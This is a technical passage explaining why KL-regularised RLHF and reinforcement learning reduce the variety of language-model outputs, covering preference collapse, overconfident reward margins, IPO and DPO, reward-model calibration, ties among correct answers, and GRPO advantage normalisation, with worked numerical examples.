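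A forward KL penalty also doesn't turn training into the mass-covering fit described in textbooks. With the standard penalty, maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the optimal policy. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that maximizing the objective with a forward penalty is not the same as minimizing a forward KL divergence, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. The objective still averages rewards over the policy's own answers, so any target that made the two equivalent would have to change along with the policy.

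To minimize the forward KL divergence from the standard optimal policy, a developer would have to fine-tune the model on samples from that policy, which are generally impractical to obtain. Some methods approximate this by fine-tuning on a model's own high-scoring answers. Even doing this perfectly wouldn't help in the drinks example, since a model that matches a 99.6:0.4 target would still output coffee 99.6% of the time.

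*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes, in the abstract of its 2026 version presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, that the targets of both penalties tend to concentrate on a single high-reward region under common settings, such as a small β.

### Preference collapse

If a majority opinion shouldn't take over, what proportions should a policy aim for? Xiao and colleagues propose that it should give each answer in proportion to e^r:

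π(y|x) = e^(r(x,y)) / Σ e^(r(x,y′)), summed over all possible answers y′.

They call this preference matching. In the drinks example, it means suggesting coffee 60% of the time. They intend it only for prompts without a single correct answer, such as a restaurant chain's choice between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. A model that almost always picked the dish preferred by a modest majority of customers could lead the chain to a poor decision.

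Even with a perfect reward model, standard RLHF generally doesn't produce answers in the same proportions as people prefer them. In the extreme case, called preference collapse, the policy virtually disregards a minority's preferences. One cause is a small β. Xiao and colleagues calculate that if the reference model gives two answers equally often, more than 70% of people prefer one of them, and β = 0.1, the trained policy gives the preferred answer over 99% of the time.

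Their main explanation, however, is a lopsided reference model. If the reference model almost never gives one of two answers, the policy will almost never give that answer either, unless its reward exceeds the other's by enough to compensate. They also show that the reference model's odds still affect the result under f-divergences, a broad family of penalties that includes both directions of KL.

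One experiment measured how strongly reference models favor one response over another by generating two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two older open models. The reference model's relative probability for the first response was often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. The suspected cause is length. Every additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so a long response is usually far less likely than a short one.

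If so, the measurement is weak evidence about minority opinions. A particular long reply in favour of tea might be a million times less likely than a particular short one in favour of coffee, but there are vastly more ways to write a long reply, so the reference model could still recommend tea half the time.

### A penalty that matches preferences

Xiao and colleagues then looked for a term R(π) that would make preference matching the best solution when added to the reward. For answers with probabilities π_i and rewards r_i, the objective is to maximize Σ π_i(r_i + R(π_i)) while the probabilities add up to one. At the maximum,

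r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) = constant.

Under preference matching, r_i equals log π_i plus a constant. Substituting this gives a differential equation for R, and its solution is

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The terms with C₁ and C₂ add the same amount to the objective for every policy, so apart from the reward, only −log π matters. Its average over the policy's answers is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. The new objective is reward plus entropy, with a weight of one on the entropy. This is equivalent to reward with a KL penalty, where β = 1 and the reference model gives every possible text the same probability.

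That uniform reference model is a problem in practice because almost all the texts a language model can produce are meaningless, and there are a huge number of them. OPT-1.3B, for example, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens. Suppose a good answer is preferred to each of a thousand bad ones 95% to 5%. Preference matching makes the good answer about 20 times as likely as any single bad one, but the bad ones together still make up 98% of the replies. An ordinary reference model prevents this by assigning nonsense very little probability, and a small β helps by widening the gap between good and bad answers.

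The plain method did fail to produce natural text in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and fluent text usually scores low. With OPT-1.3B, the plain method's perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. With Llama-2-7B, the figures were 7.15 and 5.48, and one of the plain method's sample outputs degenerated into repeating the word "thank".

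They therefore used a conditional version, which applies the entropy term where the reference model's probability is at least a threshold α, and an ordinary KL penalty where it is lower. They tested it on a public dataset of human preferences, with α set to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. They measured success by generating pairs of responses and calculating the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences, which is zero when the two match perfectly.

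At best, this divergence fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and by 41% for OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68). The improvement depended on the settings. With the rewards divided by β = 0.1, the best reduction for Llama-2-7B was only 13%. The measure compares the probabilities of exact texts, so differences in length also affect it.

These experiments don't show a gain in variety. The conditional method produced lower entropy than standard RLHF in every setting tested. The paper suggests this may be because the method focuses the policy on responses above the threshold. But its responses were much longer, up to about 250 tokens compared with roughly 110. The entropy values, mostly around 1, look like averages per token. If so, the longer responses could have had higher total entropy. None of the reported measures counts how many different ideas or opinions the responses contain.

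### Positive probability is not useful variety

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) argue that a KL penalty prevents a generator from collapsing to a single output or a small set of them. They train the generator to write wrong steps in mathematical solutions, while a reward model learns to detect them. They prove that if the reference model gives every possible output a nonzero probability, the generator's optimal policy does too, because it multiplies each of those probabilities by a positive exponential.

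The proof is correct that no finite reward can reduce an answer's probability to zero, so a later change in the rewards could make the answer common again. This matters in the paper's setting, where a successful trick loses its value once the reward model learns to recognize it.

But an answer can keep a positive probability and still never appear. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs as the KL coefficient approaches zero. They use a coefficient of 0.01 with rewards of −1, 0 and 1. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and their expected rewards differ by 1, the KL penalty alone would make the one with the higher reward e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, the same ratio as in GX-Chen and colleagues' example. Their objective also includes an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01, which halves the exponent,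 but the ratio is still e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. Juneja and colleagues' proof excludes policies that give some outputs zero probability. GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward answer to have a high probability, which is closer to what a user would notice. The table applies two measures of variety to the drinks example. The effective number is the Vendi Score with coffee and tea treated as unrelated answers.

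| Source of the replies | Coffee : tea | Effective number of answers | Chance of seeing tea in 16 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's preferences | 60 : 40 | 1.96 | 99.97% |
| Reference model | 80 : 20 | 1.65 | 97% |
| Optimal policy, β = 1 | 86 : 14 | 1.51 | 92% |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.1 | 99.6 : 0.4 | 1.03 | 7% |

Tea has a positive probability in every row, but in the last row a user would see it only about once in 230 replies, on average. An ordinary language model's output layer gives every token some probability before and after training, so even a model that almost always repeats itself gives the alternatives a positive probability. Many systems discard the least likely tokens when they generate text, which can turn a very small probability into zero.

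## Why do reward models overstate how much better one answer is?

In the drinks example, coffee's reward margin over tea was 0.405 because 60% of people preferred coffee. A reward model can learn that margin only from data that reflects the 60:40 split. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, which would record that one person chose coffee but not that 40% of people would have chosen tea. A reward model that fits such labels closely will predict a near-certain preference where the real one is mild.

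### A loss with no minimum

Suppose ten people compare answers A and B, and seven prefer A. For a reward margin m, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

−0.7 log σ(m) − 0.3 log σ(−m).

The loss is lowest at a margin of m = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, where the model predicts that 70% of people prefer A. A larger margin would lower the loss on the seven labels that favor A, but raise it by more on the three that favor B.

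If only one person labels the pair and picks A, the second term disappears and the loss has no minimum, as with a single ranking. It falls from 0.31 at a margin of 1 to 0.049 at a margin of 3 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. There is a 30% chance that the person picks B instead, and training then pushes the margin just as far in the wrong direction.

Preference data are separable if a model can score the preferred answer higher in every pair. Nothing in the dataset then limits how large the margins can grow. Training only a reward model's last layer can be enough to separate the data. Liu and colleagues explain that this layer takes a weighted sum of features of the text, so training it alone is a logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features. They list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. With that many weights, the layer can fit any labels on up to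 4,096 pairs, provided their feature differences are linearly independent. Developers usually train the rest of the network too, which lets the model fit more pairs.

When a network hasn't memorized its data, disagreement between similar pairs still limits the margins, so how far they grow toward infinity varies among real reward models.

### What stops the margin from growing

Training slows as the margin m grows, because the gradient of the loss shrinks in proportion to 1 − σ(m). If gradient descent adjusted a single margin directly, reaching a prediction of 99.9% would take about ten times as many steps as reaching 99%. So when developers stop training early, the stopping time determines how large the margins get.

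Regularization can also stop them. The table shows which margin gives the lowest loss under several kinds of training, for a pair where 70% of people would prefer A. Label smoothing makes each label slightly uncertain, here by giving 90% to the chosen answer and 10% to the other instead of 100% and 0%.

| Labels and regularization | Best margin | Predicted share preferring A |
|---|---|---|
| One label for A, no regularization | unlimited | approaches 100% |
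| One label for A, penalty of 0.001 m² | 4.66 | 99.1% |
| One label for A, penalty of 0.01 m² | 2.82 | 94% |
| One label for A, 10% label smoothing | 2.20 | 90% |
| Ten labels, seven of them for A | 0.85 | 70% |

Only the last row uses information about how many people agree. The other rows would be the same whether 51% or 95% of people preferred A, as long as the one annotator chose it. Limiting the scores may not help much either. The InternLM2 penalty, which kept scores between −5 and 5, still allows a margin of 10, equivalent to a predicted preference of 99.995%.

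### A 70% preference fitted as 99%

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often, and the reward model predicts that 99% of people prefer A when the true share is 70%. The optimal policy then has these odds of A against B:

| Share preferring A | Margin | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (true) | 0.85 | 2.3 : 1 | about 4,800 : 1 |
| 99% (fitted) | 4.60 | 99 : 1 | about 10²⁰ : 1 |

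At β = 1, calibrating the reward model would raise the share of replies in which the policy gives B from 1% to 30%. At β = 0.1, the policy would almost never give B, with or without calibration. As with the two drinks, accurate margins are not enough to preserve variety when β is small.

Raising β can't fully correct the overstatement either, because the reward model doesn't overstate every margin by the same factor. With the fitted margin, β would have to be about 5.4 to restore the 70:30 split. But if the reward model also predicts 99% on a pair where the true share is 95%, the right β for that pair is about 1.6.

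### When the KL penalty stops working

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where everyone prefers answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry model then requires an infinite margin between their rewards, so the optimal policy never gives B, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty constrains the policy less as the fitted preference gets closer to certainty.

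Small samples make this worse because they can make real disagreement look unanimous. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80% that looks like 100% in a small dataset. At that rate, three annotators would all choose the majority's answer 51% of the time, and a pair judged by only one annotator always looks unanimous.

They trace the problem to what standard RLHF maximizes. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the reward part of the objective is equivalent to the average of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to a competing one. Raising p from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to this quantity, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31, even though the second change wins over only nine more people in a thousand.

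In October 2023, Azar and colleagues posted an alternative called identity preference optimization (IPO), which maximizes p itself, minus the KL penalty. An answer's reward is then its average probability of beating a competing answer. This probability is between 0 and 1, so the rewards of two answers can't differ by more than 1. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO in the same way, with the competing answers drawn from the reference model.

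IPO can train a policy directly on preference pairs. If A is the preferred answer, the loss is the square of

log[π(A) π_ref(B) / (π(B) π_ref(A))] − 1/(2β).

The logarithm measures how far training has shifted the odds toward A. The loss is zero when the shift equals 1/(2β) and rises again if the policy goes further. Reaching this target multiplies the odds by 1.6 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.1.

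IPO limits the overstatement but doesn't remove it. With one label per pair, the target is the same whether 70% or 100% of people prefer A. If the dataset included all ten labels, split seven to three, the total squared error would be smallest at a shift of 0.2/β. At β = 0.1, the odds would then be about 7 to 1 rather than 148 to 1. Repeated labels therefore help IPO too, but even with complete information it isn't designed to reproduce people's 70:30 split.

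Azar and colleagues tested IPO on toy policies and left tests on language models to future work. In one test, a policy chose among three answers and learned from three comparisons, in which the first answer beat both others and the second beat the third. The policy trained with DPO ended up always choosing the first answer, whatever the value of β. The policy trained with IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when β was large.

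### Why DPO is more exposed

DPO has the same problem because it applies the Bradley-Terry loss to its implicit reward. When each pair has only one label, training on this loss keeps raising the policy's odds of producing the preferred answer over the rejected one.

In standard RLHF, the reward model can underfit the preference data, which keeps the reward gap between two answers finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting protects standard RLHF in practice. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, although developers can still stop its training early. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats this argument and warns that DPO may converge to policies that always give the same answer.

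However, the preferred answer can become less likely even as the margin grows. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so both probabilities can fall as long as the rejected answer's falls faster. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, and whether variety falls depends on what those answers are.

### How well calibrated are reward models?

A reward model is calibrated if, among pairs where it gives one answer a 70% chance of being preferred, people choose that answer 70% of the time. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequencies. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) cautions that measures that group predictions can give a good score to a model that makes the same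 prediction every time. For example, if the answers in each pair appear in random order, a reward model that always predicts 50% will have almost no calibration error, though it doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured this error for the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark where each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence may be less informative in mathematics because a small error can make a whole answer wrong.

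These results don't show whether reward margins are too large, because expected calibration error uses the absolute size of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so overconfidence and underconfidence count the same. The formula in the paper's appendix also divides each answer's raw score by the sum of the four scores, whereas the Bradley-Terry model requires exponentials of the scores. This may be shorthand, but if the calculation followed the printed formula, the errors would not describe Bradley-Terry margins.

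A benchmark with one correct answer per question can show how often a reward model is right, but not how many people share a preference. A reward model could be justifiably 99% confident in correct mathematical answers and still be 99% confident that one story is better than another when readers are evenly divided. For variety on open-ended prompts, this overconfidence about preferences matters more than errors about correctness, and measuring it requires several people to judge the same pair.

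Other recent calibration figures have similar limits. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration errors of 10.6% and 5.2% on the original RewardBench for two reward models that predict probabilities for quality ratings, compared with 26.7% for Qwen-2.5-32B. The paper says its training method prevents overconfidence, but none of the three models was an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model.

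*WildReward* (2026) reports an error of only 2.8% for a reward model trained on real user conversations, but measured it after Platt scaling, which converts a margin to a confidence of σ(a × margin + b). The researchers chose a and b to fit half of the test data, then measured the error on the other half. If every margin had been five times larger, the fitted a would have been five times smaller and the error would have been the same. The result therefore shows that the model's margins help predict its accuracy, but not that they are the right size. A developer who trained a policy on the unscaled rewards would not benefit from the correction.

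If a correction doesn't shrink every margin by the same factor, there may be no set of rewards that produces the corrected margins. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recalibrated open preference models in case they were overconfident. It used histogram binning, which replaces each predicted probability with the frequency observed among similar predictions. This works for predicting choices within a pair. But three answers with scores of 0, 2 and 4 have margins of 2, 2 and 4. If the correction changed these to 1, 1 and 1.5, no three scores could produce them, because the two smaller margins must add up to the largest.

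### Training on degrees of agreement

The most direct remedy is to train on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who preferred each answer. As in the ten-person example, the loss is then lowest at a finite difference in reward, where the predicted probability equals the observed share. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses these shares to train a group of reward models, so that the proportion of models favouring an answer matches the proportion of people who do.

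Suitable data are scarce. One dataset used in that work had three to five annotators per pair, but another originally had only one for most comparisons. Other labels came from votes by several reward models, which measure disagreement between models rather than people. Even a few annotators per pair may not be enough. When 70% of people prefer A, three annotators will all agree 37% of the time, and five will all agree 17% of the time. When all the annotators agree on a pair, the loss again has no minimum, so soft labels work best with some regularization.

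Collecting several labels per prompt may not always be the best use of annotators' time. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trained language-model judges to predict how people's preferences divide. One set learned by reinforcement learning from 50,000 prompts with one label each, and another by supervised fine-tuning from 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. Although both sets used 50,000 labels, the judges trained on single labels did better. The training methods also differed, so the way the labels were distributed may not explain the result. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn how preferences divide from single labels if it sees many different prompts and doesn't memorize them.

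The judges learned better from a reward based on the Brier score than from one based on the logarithm of the predicted probability. The paper suggests that the logarithmic reward made training unstable because it severely punishes confident mistakes. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probability, so it can't exceed 1 even for a confident mistake.

Some methods change how the loss treats the margin. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) divides the margin by a temperature learned for each group of annotators with similar values, so the same difference in scores can mean a weaker preference in one group than in another. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) proposes adapting the margin to how subjective a comparison is, on the grounds that the Bradley-Terry model is sensitive to noisy labels. Requiring a fixed margin can instead make the learned margin larger. If the loss is −log σ(m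 − 1), with the 0.01 m² penalty from the table, the best margin rises from 2.82 to 3.57.

Thies and colleagues, *WildReward* and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* report results about reward models, and *Judging with Confidence* reports results about judges. These results don't measure how many kinds of answer a policy gives after training. Azar and colleagues tracked a policy's probabilities, but only over three or four possible answers, so it is still unclear how much variety a better-calibrated reward model would preserve in a real language model.

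### Rewards learned from best-of-n pairs

How developers choose which answers to compare also affects the margins. They often build preference pairs by drawing n answers from a base model and using the best one as the preferred answer. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows what a reward model learns from such pairs when the annotator always identifies the best answer.

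The simplest case draws the rejected answer separately from the base model. With unlimited data and no ties, the learned reward is

r(x,y) = log(P_best(y|x) / P_base(y|x)) + c(x),

where P_best is the probability that y wins a best-of-n draw, P_base is its probability under the base model, and c(x) is a constant for each prompt. The margins are finite because the separately drawn answer is sometimes better than the winner of the n draws. They reflect how the developer sampled the answers, rather than how many people prefer one to the other.

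When each individual answer is rare, the reward is approximately (n − 1) log q plus a constant, where q is the share of the base model's answers that are no better than y. The table compares an answer at the 90th percentile of quality with one at the median. The last column gives the optimal policy when the base model is also the reference model.

| n used to build pairs | Margin | Predicted preference | Optimal policy at β = 0.1 |
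|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 64% | about best-of-11 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 85% | about best-of-31 |
| 16 | 8.82 | 99.99% | about best-of-151 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy reproduces best-of-n with the n used to build the pairs. A smaller β multiplies n − 1 by 1/β, which has the same effect as using a much larger n.

The reward depends only on an answer's rank among the base model's answers. Among a hundred stories, the 90th-percentile story outscores the median story by the same margin whether the stories are almost equally good or differ greatly in quality. The scores of the base model's answers therefore have a standard deviation of about n − 1 on every prompt. This uniform spread resembles reward collapse, but it comes from the way the pairs were built and would occur even without overfitting.

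In practice, developers usually take the rejected answer from the same n draws, either at random or by choosing the worst. With a perfect annotator, the better answer in each pair then always wins. Pukdee and colleagues show that the loss has no finite minimum if the rewards are unbounded. Collecting more of these pairs doesn't help, because the worse answer is never labeled as preferred. If the rewards are bounded, then as n grows the learned margins approach those of the versions with separately drawn rejected answers.

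Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger n when labels are scarce, because wider margins make the correct order easier to learn. They tested this with answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using an existing reward model to label the pairs. Training on 2,048 pairs with n = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with n = 2. But in a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, training with n = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than with n = 8, because pairs from large draws rarely include answers of middling quality.

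These experiments measured only how accurately the reward model ordered answers, and Pukdee and colleagues leave the effect on policies open. Their formula suggests that following the advice could reduce variety. A developer who raised n from 2 to 16 to use fewer labels would make the margins about 15 times larger, and would have to raise β by the same factor to keep the policy equally varied.

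## What happens when many answers are equally good?

When two answers get exactly the same score, the optimal policy keeps them in the reference model's proportions, so a rare good answer stays rare. If the reference model gives A 15 times as often as an equally good answer B, the optimal policy keeps that ratio at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with a ratio of that size and note that the rule also holds for a forward KL penalty.

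### Ties among correct answers

Verifiable rewards tie all the time, because every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses a small example with five possible answers, three of them correct. The formula for the optimal policy gives these shares:

| | Correct answer A | Correct answer B | Correct answer C | Wrong answers |
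|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 22% | 18% | 50% |
| β = 1 | 15% | 32% | 26% | 27% |
| β = 0.1 | 20% | 44% | 36% | under 0.01% |
| β = 0.01 | 20% | 44% | 36% | practically 0% |

Answer A becomes twice as common, but only because probability moves to it from the wrong answers. Once the wrong answers are gone, lowering β further changes almost nothing. The optimal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed.

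Dymetman regards the filtered model as the natural target, since it is the always-correct policy closest to the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues see this closeness as a defect, because training can't make a rare correct answer more likely than a common correct one. Whether that is a problem depends on why the answer is rare. A clumsy proof may be rare for good reason, but when a user asks for a random number, there is no good reason for 2 to be rare.

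When three answers are equally correct and the objective has no KL penalty, a policy that always gives one of them earns the same reward as a policy that uses all three.

### One number instead of two

GX-Chen and colleagues tested exact ties in reward by asking the language model Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2. The model received a reward of 1 for writing either number in the required format and 0 for anything else. The optimal policy would correct the formatting and keep the model's original ratio of 1s to 2s.

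Most runs learned the task, with rewards close to 1. But across several random seeds and KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up writing the same number every time. For most of them, that number was 1, which the untrained model already favoured.

If the starting ratio between the two numbers were extremely lopsided, the optimum itself could look like a single answer. That seems unlikely here, since many runs with a reshaped reward kept using both numbers. Training apparently removed variety that the objective would have allowed, and there are at least three possible reasons.

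### Chance drift

Each update uses only a sample of the policy's answers. Suppose 1 and 2 are both correct, the policy writes them equally often, and a group of samples contains eight correct answers. Those eight split evenly only 27% of the time. Otherwise, the number that appears more often gets more total reinforcement. The next group is sampled from the shifted policy, and the reward doesn't correct the shift. If one number becomes so rare that it stops appearing in the samples, training can no longer reinforce it.

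In the simplest model of drift, each update moves the proportions randomly around their current values. About 60% of runs then settle on a number that starts with a 60% share. Drift could therefore explain why a run settles on the number the reference model uses less, which the formula for the optimal policy can't. Drift should also weaken as groups get larger, because larger samples match the policy's true proportions more closely.

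### A head start that grows

A common answer can also pull away from an equally good one without any sampling noise. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy that chooses directly among a fixed set of outcomes. They assume perfectly smooth gradient ascent on the expected reward and derive

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

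Here p_i is the current probability of outcome i, and its advantage a_i is its reward minus the policy's average reward. The theorem weights each advantage by the outcome's probability because a policy samples common outcomes more often and so reinforces them more often. The abstract omits this weighting and describes the log-ratio as changing linearly with the difference in reward. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage a, the right-hand side is a(p_i − p_j), so the more common one keeps gaining relative to the other.

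Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable. Working through a simple case shows how slow it can be. Suppose a policy writes 1 in 30% of its replies, 2 in 20%, and something wrong in the other 50%. Treating all the wrong replies as one outcome, the equations give:

| Share of replies that are correct | Split between 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60 : 40 |
| 90% | 69 : 31 |
| 99% | 83 : 17 |
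| 99.9% | 93 : 7 |

The feedback weakens as the policy improves, because the advantage of a correct answer equals the share of wrong answers. In the later stages, each tenfold cut in errors takes roughly ten times as long as the previous one. If every reply is correct, all the advantages are zero and the ratio stops changing. Drift also stops in that case if the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, because every reward equals the average.

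Sinha and colleagues say the equation holds with or without a KL penalty, as long as the objective remains expected return. But adding the penalty changes the objective and pulls the ratio back toward the reference model's. With a coefficient as small as 0.001, this pull is weak, so a run could lose one of the numbers early, while the model is still learning the format, and end long before the penalty brings that number back.

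### Policies that can't represent the target

Training may also fail to reach the optimal policy because the model can't represent it. Dymetman built an example small enough to calculate exactly. A policy writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and the sequence is correct if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the reference model produces a correct one about 35% of the time.

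The policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it. When it chooses the third token, it has no access to the first, so it can't reproduce the filtered model, which uses all nine correct sequences. The table shows where training ended for different values of β. The effective number of sequences is the exponential of the entropy.

| β | Entropy | Effective number of sequences | Most common sequences |
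|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 12.4 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.2 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The share of correct sequences rose to nearly 100%, but variety fell far below that of the filtered model, whose entropy is about 2.0, equivalent to choosing evenly among 7.4 sequences. Dymetman points out that the same bigram family contains policies much closer to the filtered model. However, the policy that best covers the filtered model is correct only 39% of the time, so most users wouldn't want it.

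Restricting the policy to bigrams explains only part of the narrowing. A bigram policy that copies the previous token can write 000, 111 and 222 in any proportions without making a mistake. This mixture earns the same reward as 000 alone, and with the right proportions it has a lower KL penalty. At small β, training therefore settled on a worse solution than the bigram policy could have reached.

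After removing the restriction, Dymetman found that a policy that could represent the filtered model still collapsed when β was small. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. These experiments used exact gradients, so chance drift can't be the cause. Early in training, the policy seems to move toward correct answers so quickly that it reaches a narrow solution before the penalty can spread it out, much as in the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe.

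A more realistic restriction for a larger model might be that it can change which method it uses more easily than it can stop making mistakes with that method. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%. If training could remove every mistake, the optimal policy would use them in a ratio of 53 to 47. If training could change only the choice of method, the methods' average rewards would differ by 0.1, even though all correct answers earn the same reward, and at β = 0.01 the optimal ratio would be about 22,000 to 1.

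Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a related result about what they call strategies, groups of solutions that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. With either a fixed KL penalty or a similar penalty called Jensen-Shannon divergence, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy if that strategy's reward lead is large enough relative to β.

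In Huang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen and Phi models improved at reasoning problems and then abruptly lost accuracy. This happened with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with two related algorithms, and with GRPO plus either penalty. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' loss of strategies. This failure is more severe than the narrowing in the 1-or-2 task, where the model still received nearly full reward.

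### Dividing rewards by frequency

Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the current probability of its outcome, which they estimate from the group of samples. They do this to stop common answers from gaining an advantage. If a group has 16 correct replies, 12 of them "1" and four of them "2", each "1" earns 1/0.75, or about 1.33, and each "2" earns 1/0.25, or 4. The average is 2, so training makes "1" less likely and "2" more likely. Ordinary rewards would give no signal because all 16 replies are correct.

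Without a KL penalty, this inverse probability scaling leads to a policy in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward:

p_i = r_i / Σ r_k.

Equally good outcomes therefore end up equally common, even if the reference model produced some more often than others. A KL penalty moves the result back toward the reference model. The method also sets a minimum, ε, for the estimated probability so that very rare outcomes don't get enormous rewards.

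Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems each have a known, finite set of valid answers. They trained Gemma-3 4B Instruct, a small open model, with a reward of 1 for any valid answer. The recovery rate is the share of valid answers that appear in the trained model's samples. FlowRL, the other comparison method, trains a policy to match the distribution of rewards.

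| Problem | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find causal graphs that fit the observations | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Rebuild 3D structures from a top view | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Find logical expressions that fit the data | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These are large gains on problems with exact ties, but they depend on the settings. On the causal problems, the recovery rate ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% across 15 combinations of group size and ε. The main result comes from the best combination. With only four samples per group, the method barely beat GRPO.

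The results on molecule design are harder to interpret. On one task, inverse probability scaling found 1,478 molecules above the lower quality threshold in 5,000 evaluations, while a standard method called REINVENT found only one. But when GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold, it found 100 molecules in about 1,400 evaluations. The set-ups may differ, but a weak baseline could account for much of the gain.

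Inverse probability scaling also increases variety only among the outcomes it counts. In a grid experiment, 35 paths led to one goal and seven to another, and both goals had the same reward. A policy trained with GRPO learned to go almost entirely to the first goal. With inverse probability scaling, the policy continued to reach both goals but still settled on a few paths to each.

This method would be difficult to use with a learned reward model that scores open-ended text. Sixteen stories are nearly always sixteen different texts, so each has a frequency of 1/16 and gets the same scaling. A developer would first have to decide which stories count as the same.

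The target proportions also depend on where the reward scale's zero is, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine. Rewards of 1 and 2 give a 33:67 split, but adding 10 to both changes it to 48:52.

### When scores almost tie

A learned reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same reward, and a small β magnifies the difference. Suppose two stories are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.005. At β = 0.001, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring story about 148 times as often as the other, so an error in the third decimal place of the reward is enough to determine which story it favors.

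A fixed reward model gives the same text the same score every time. If it scores one of two equally good stories slightly higher, that story gets the advantage at every update, and more sampling doesn't average the error out. By contrast, if a hundred people had no real preference between the stories, their choices would roughly balance. A systematic bias in the reward model, such as one toward familiar text, could favor the same kind of answer on many prompts.

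An answer that the reference model favors can also outgrow a slightly better one, at least for a while. Suppose answer A has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 30%, answer B has a reward of 1 and a probability of 10%, and all other answers have a reward of 0. The average reward is then 0.37. Sinha and colleagues' equation multiplies each answer's probability by the difference between its reward and the average, which gives 0.3 × 0.53 = 0.159 for A and 0.1 × 0.63 = 0.063 for B. A's probability therefore grows faster at first. As A comes to dominate, the average approaches 0.9 and A's reward is barely above it. B could then catch up, but it may already be too rare to appear in the samples.

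### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, can make near-ties matter much more. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers and converts their rewards into advantages:

advantage of answer i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The division removes all information about how far apart the scores were. The table shows two groups of four stories, one with scores 0.01 apart and the other 10 apart.

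| Story | Scores 0.01 apart | Scores 10 apart | Advantage in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.03 | 30 | +1.34 |
| Second | 3.02 | 20 | +0.45 |
| Third | 3.01 | 10 | −0.45 |
| Fourth | 3.00 | 0 | −1.34 |

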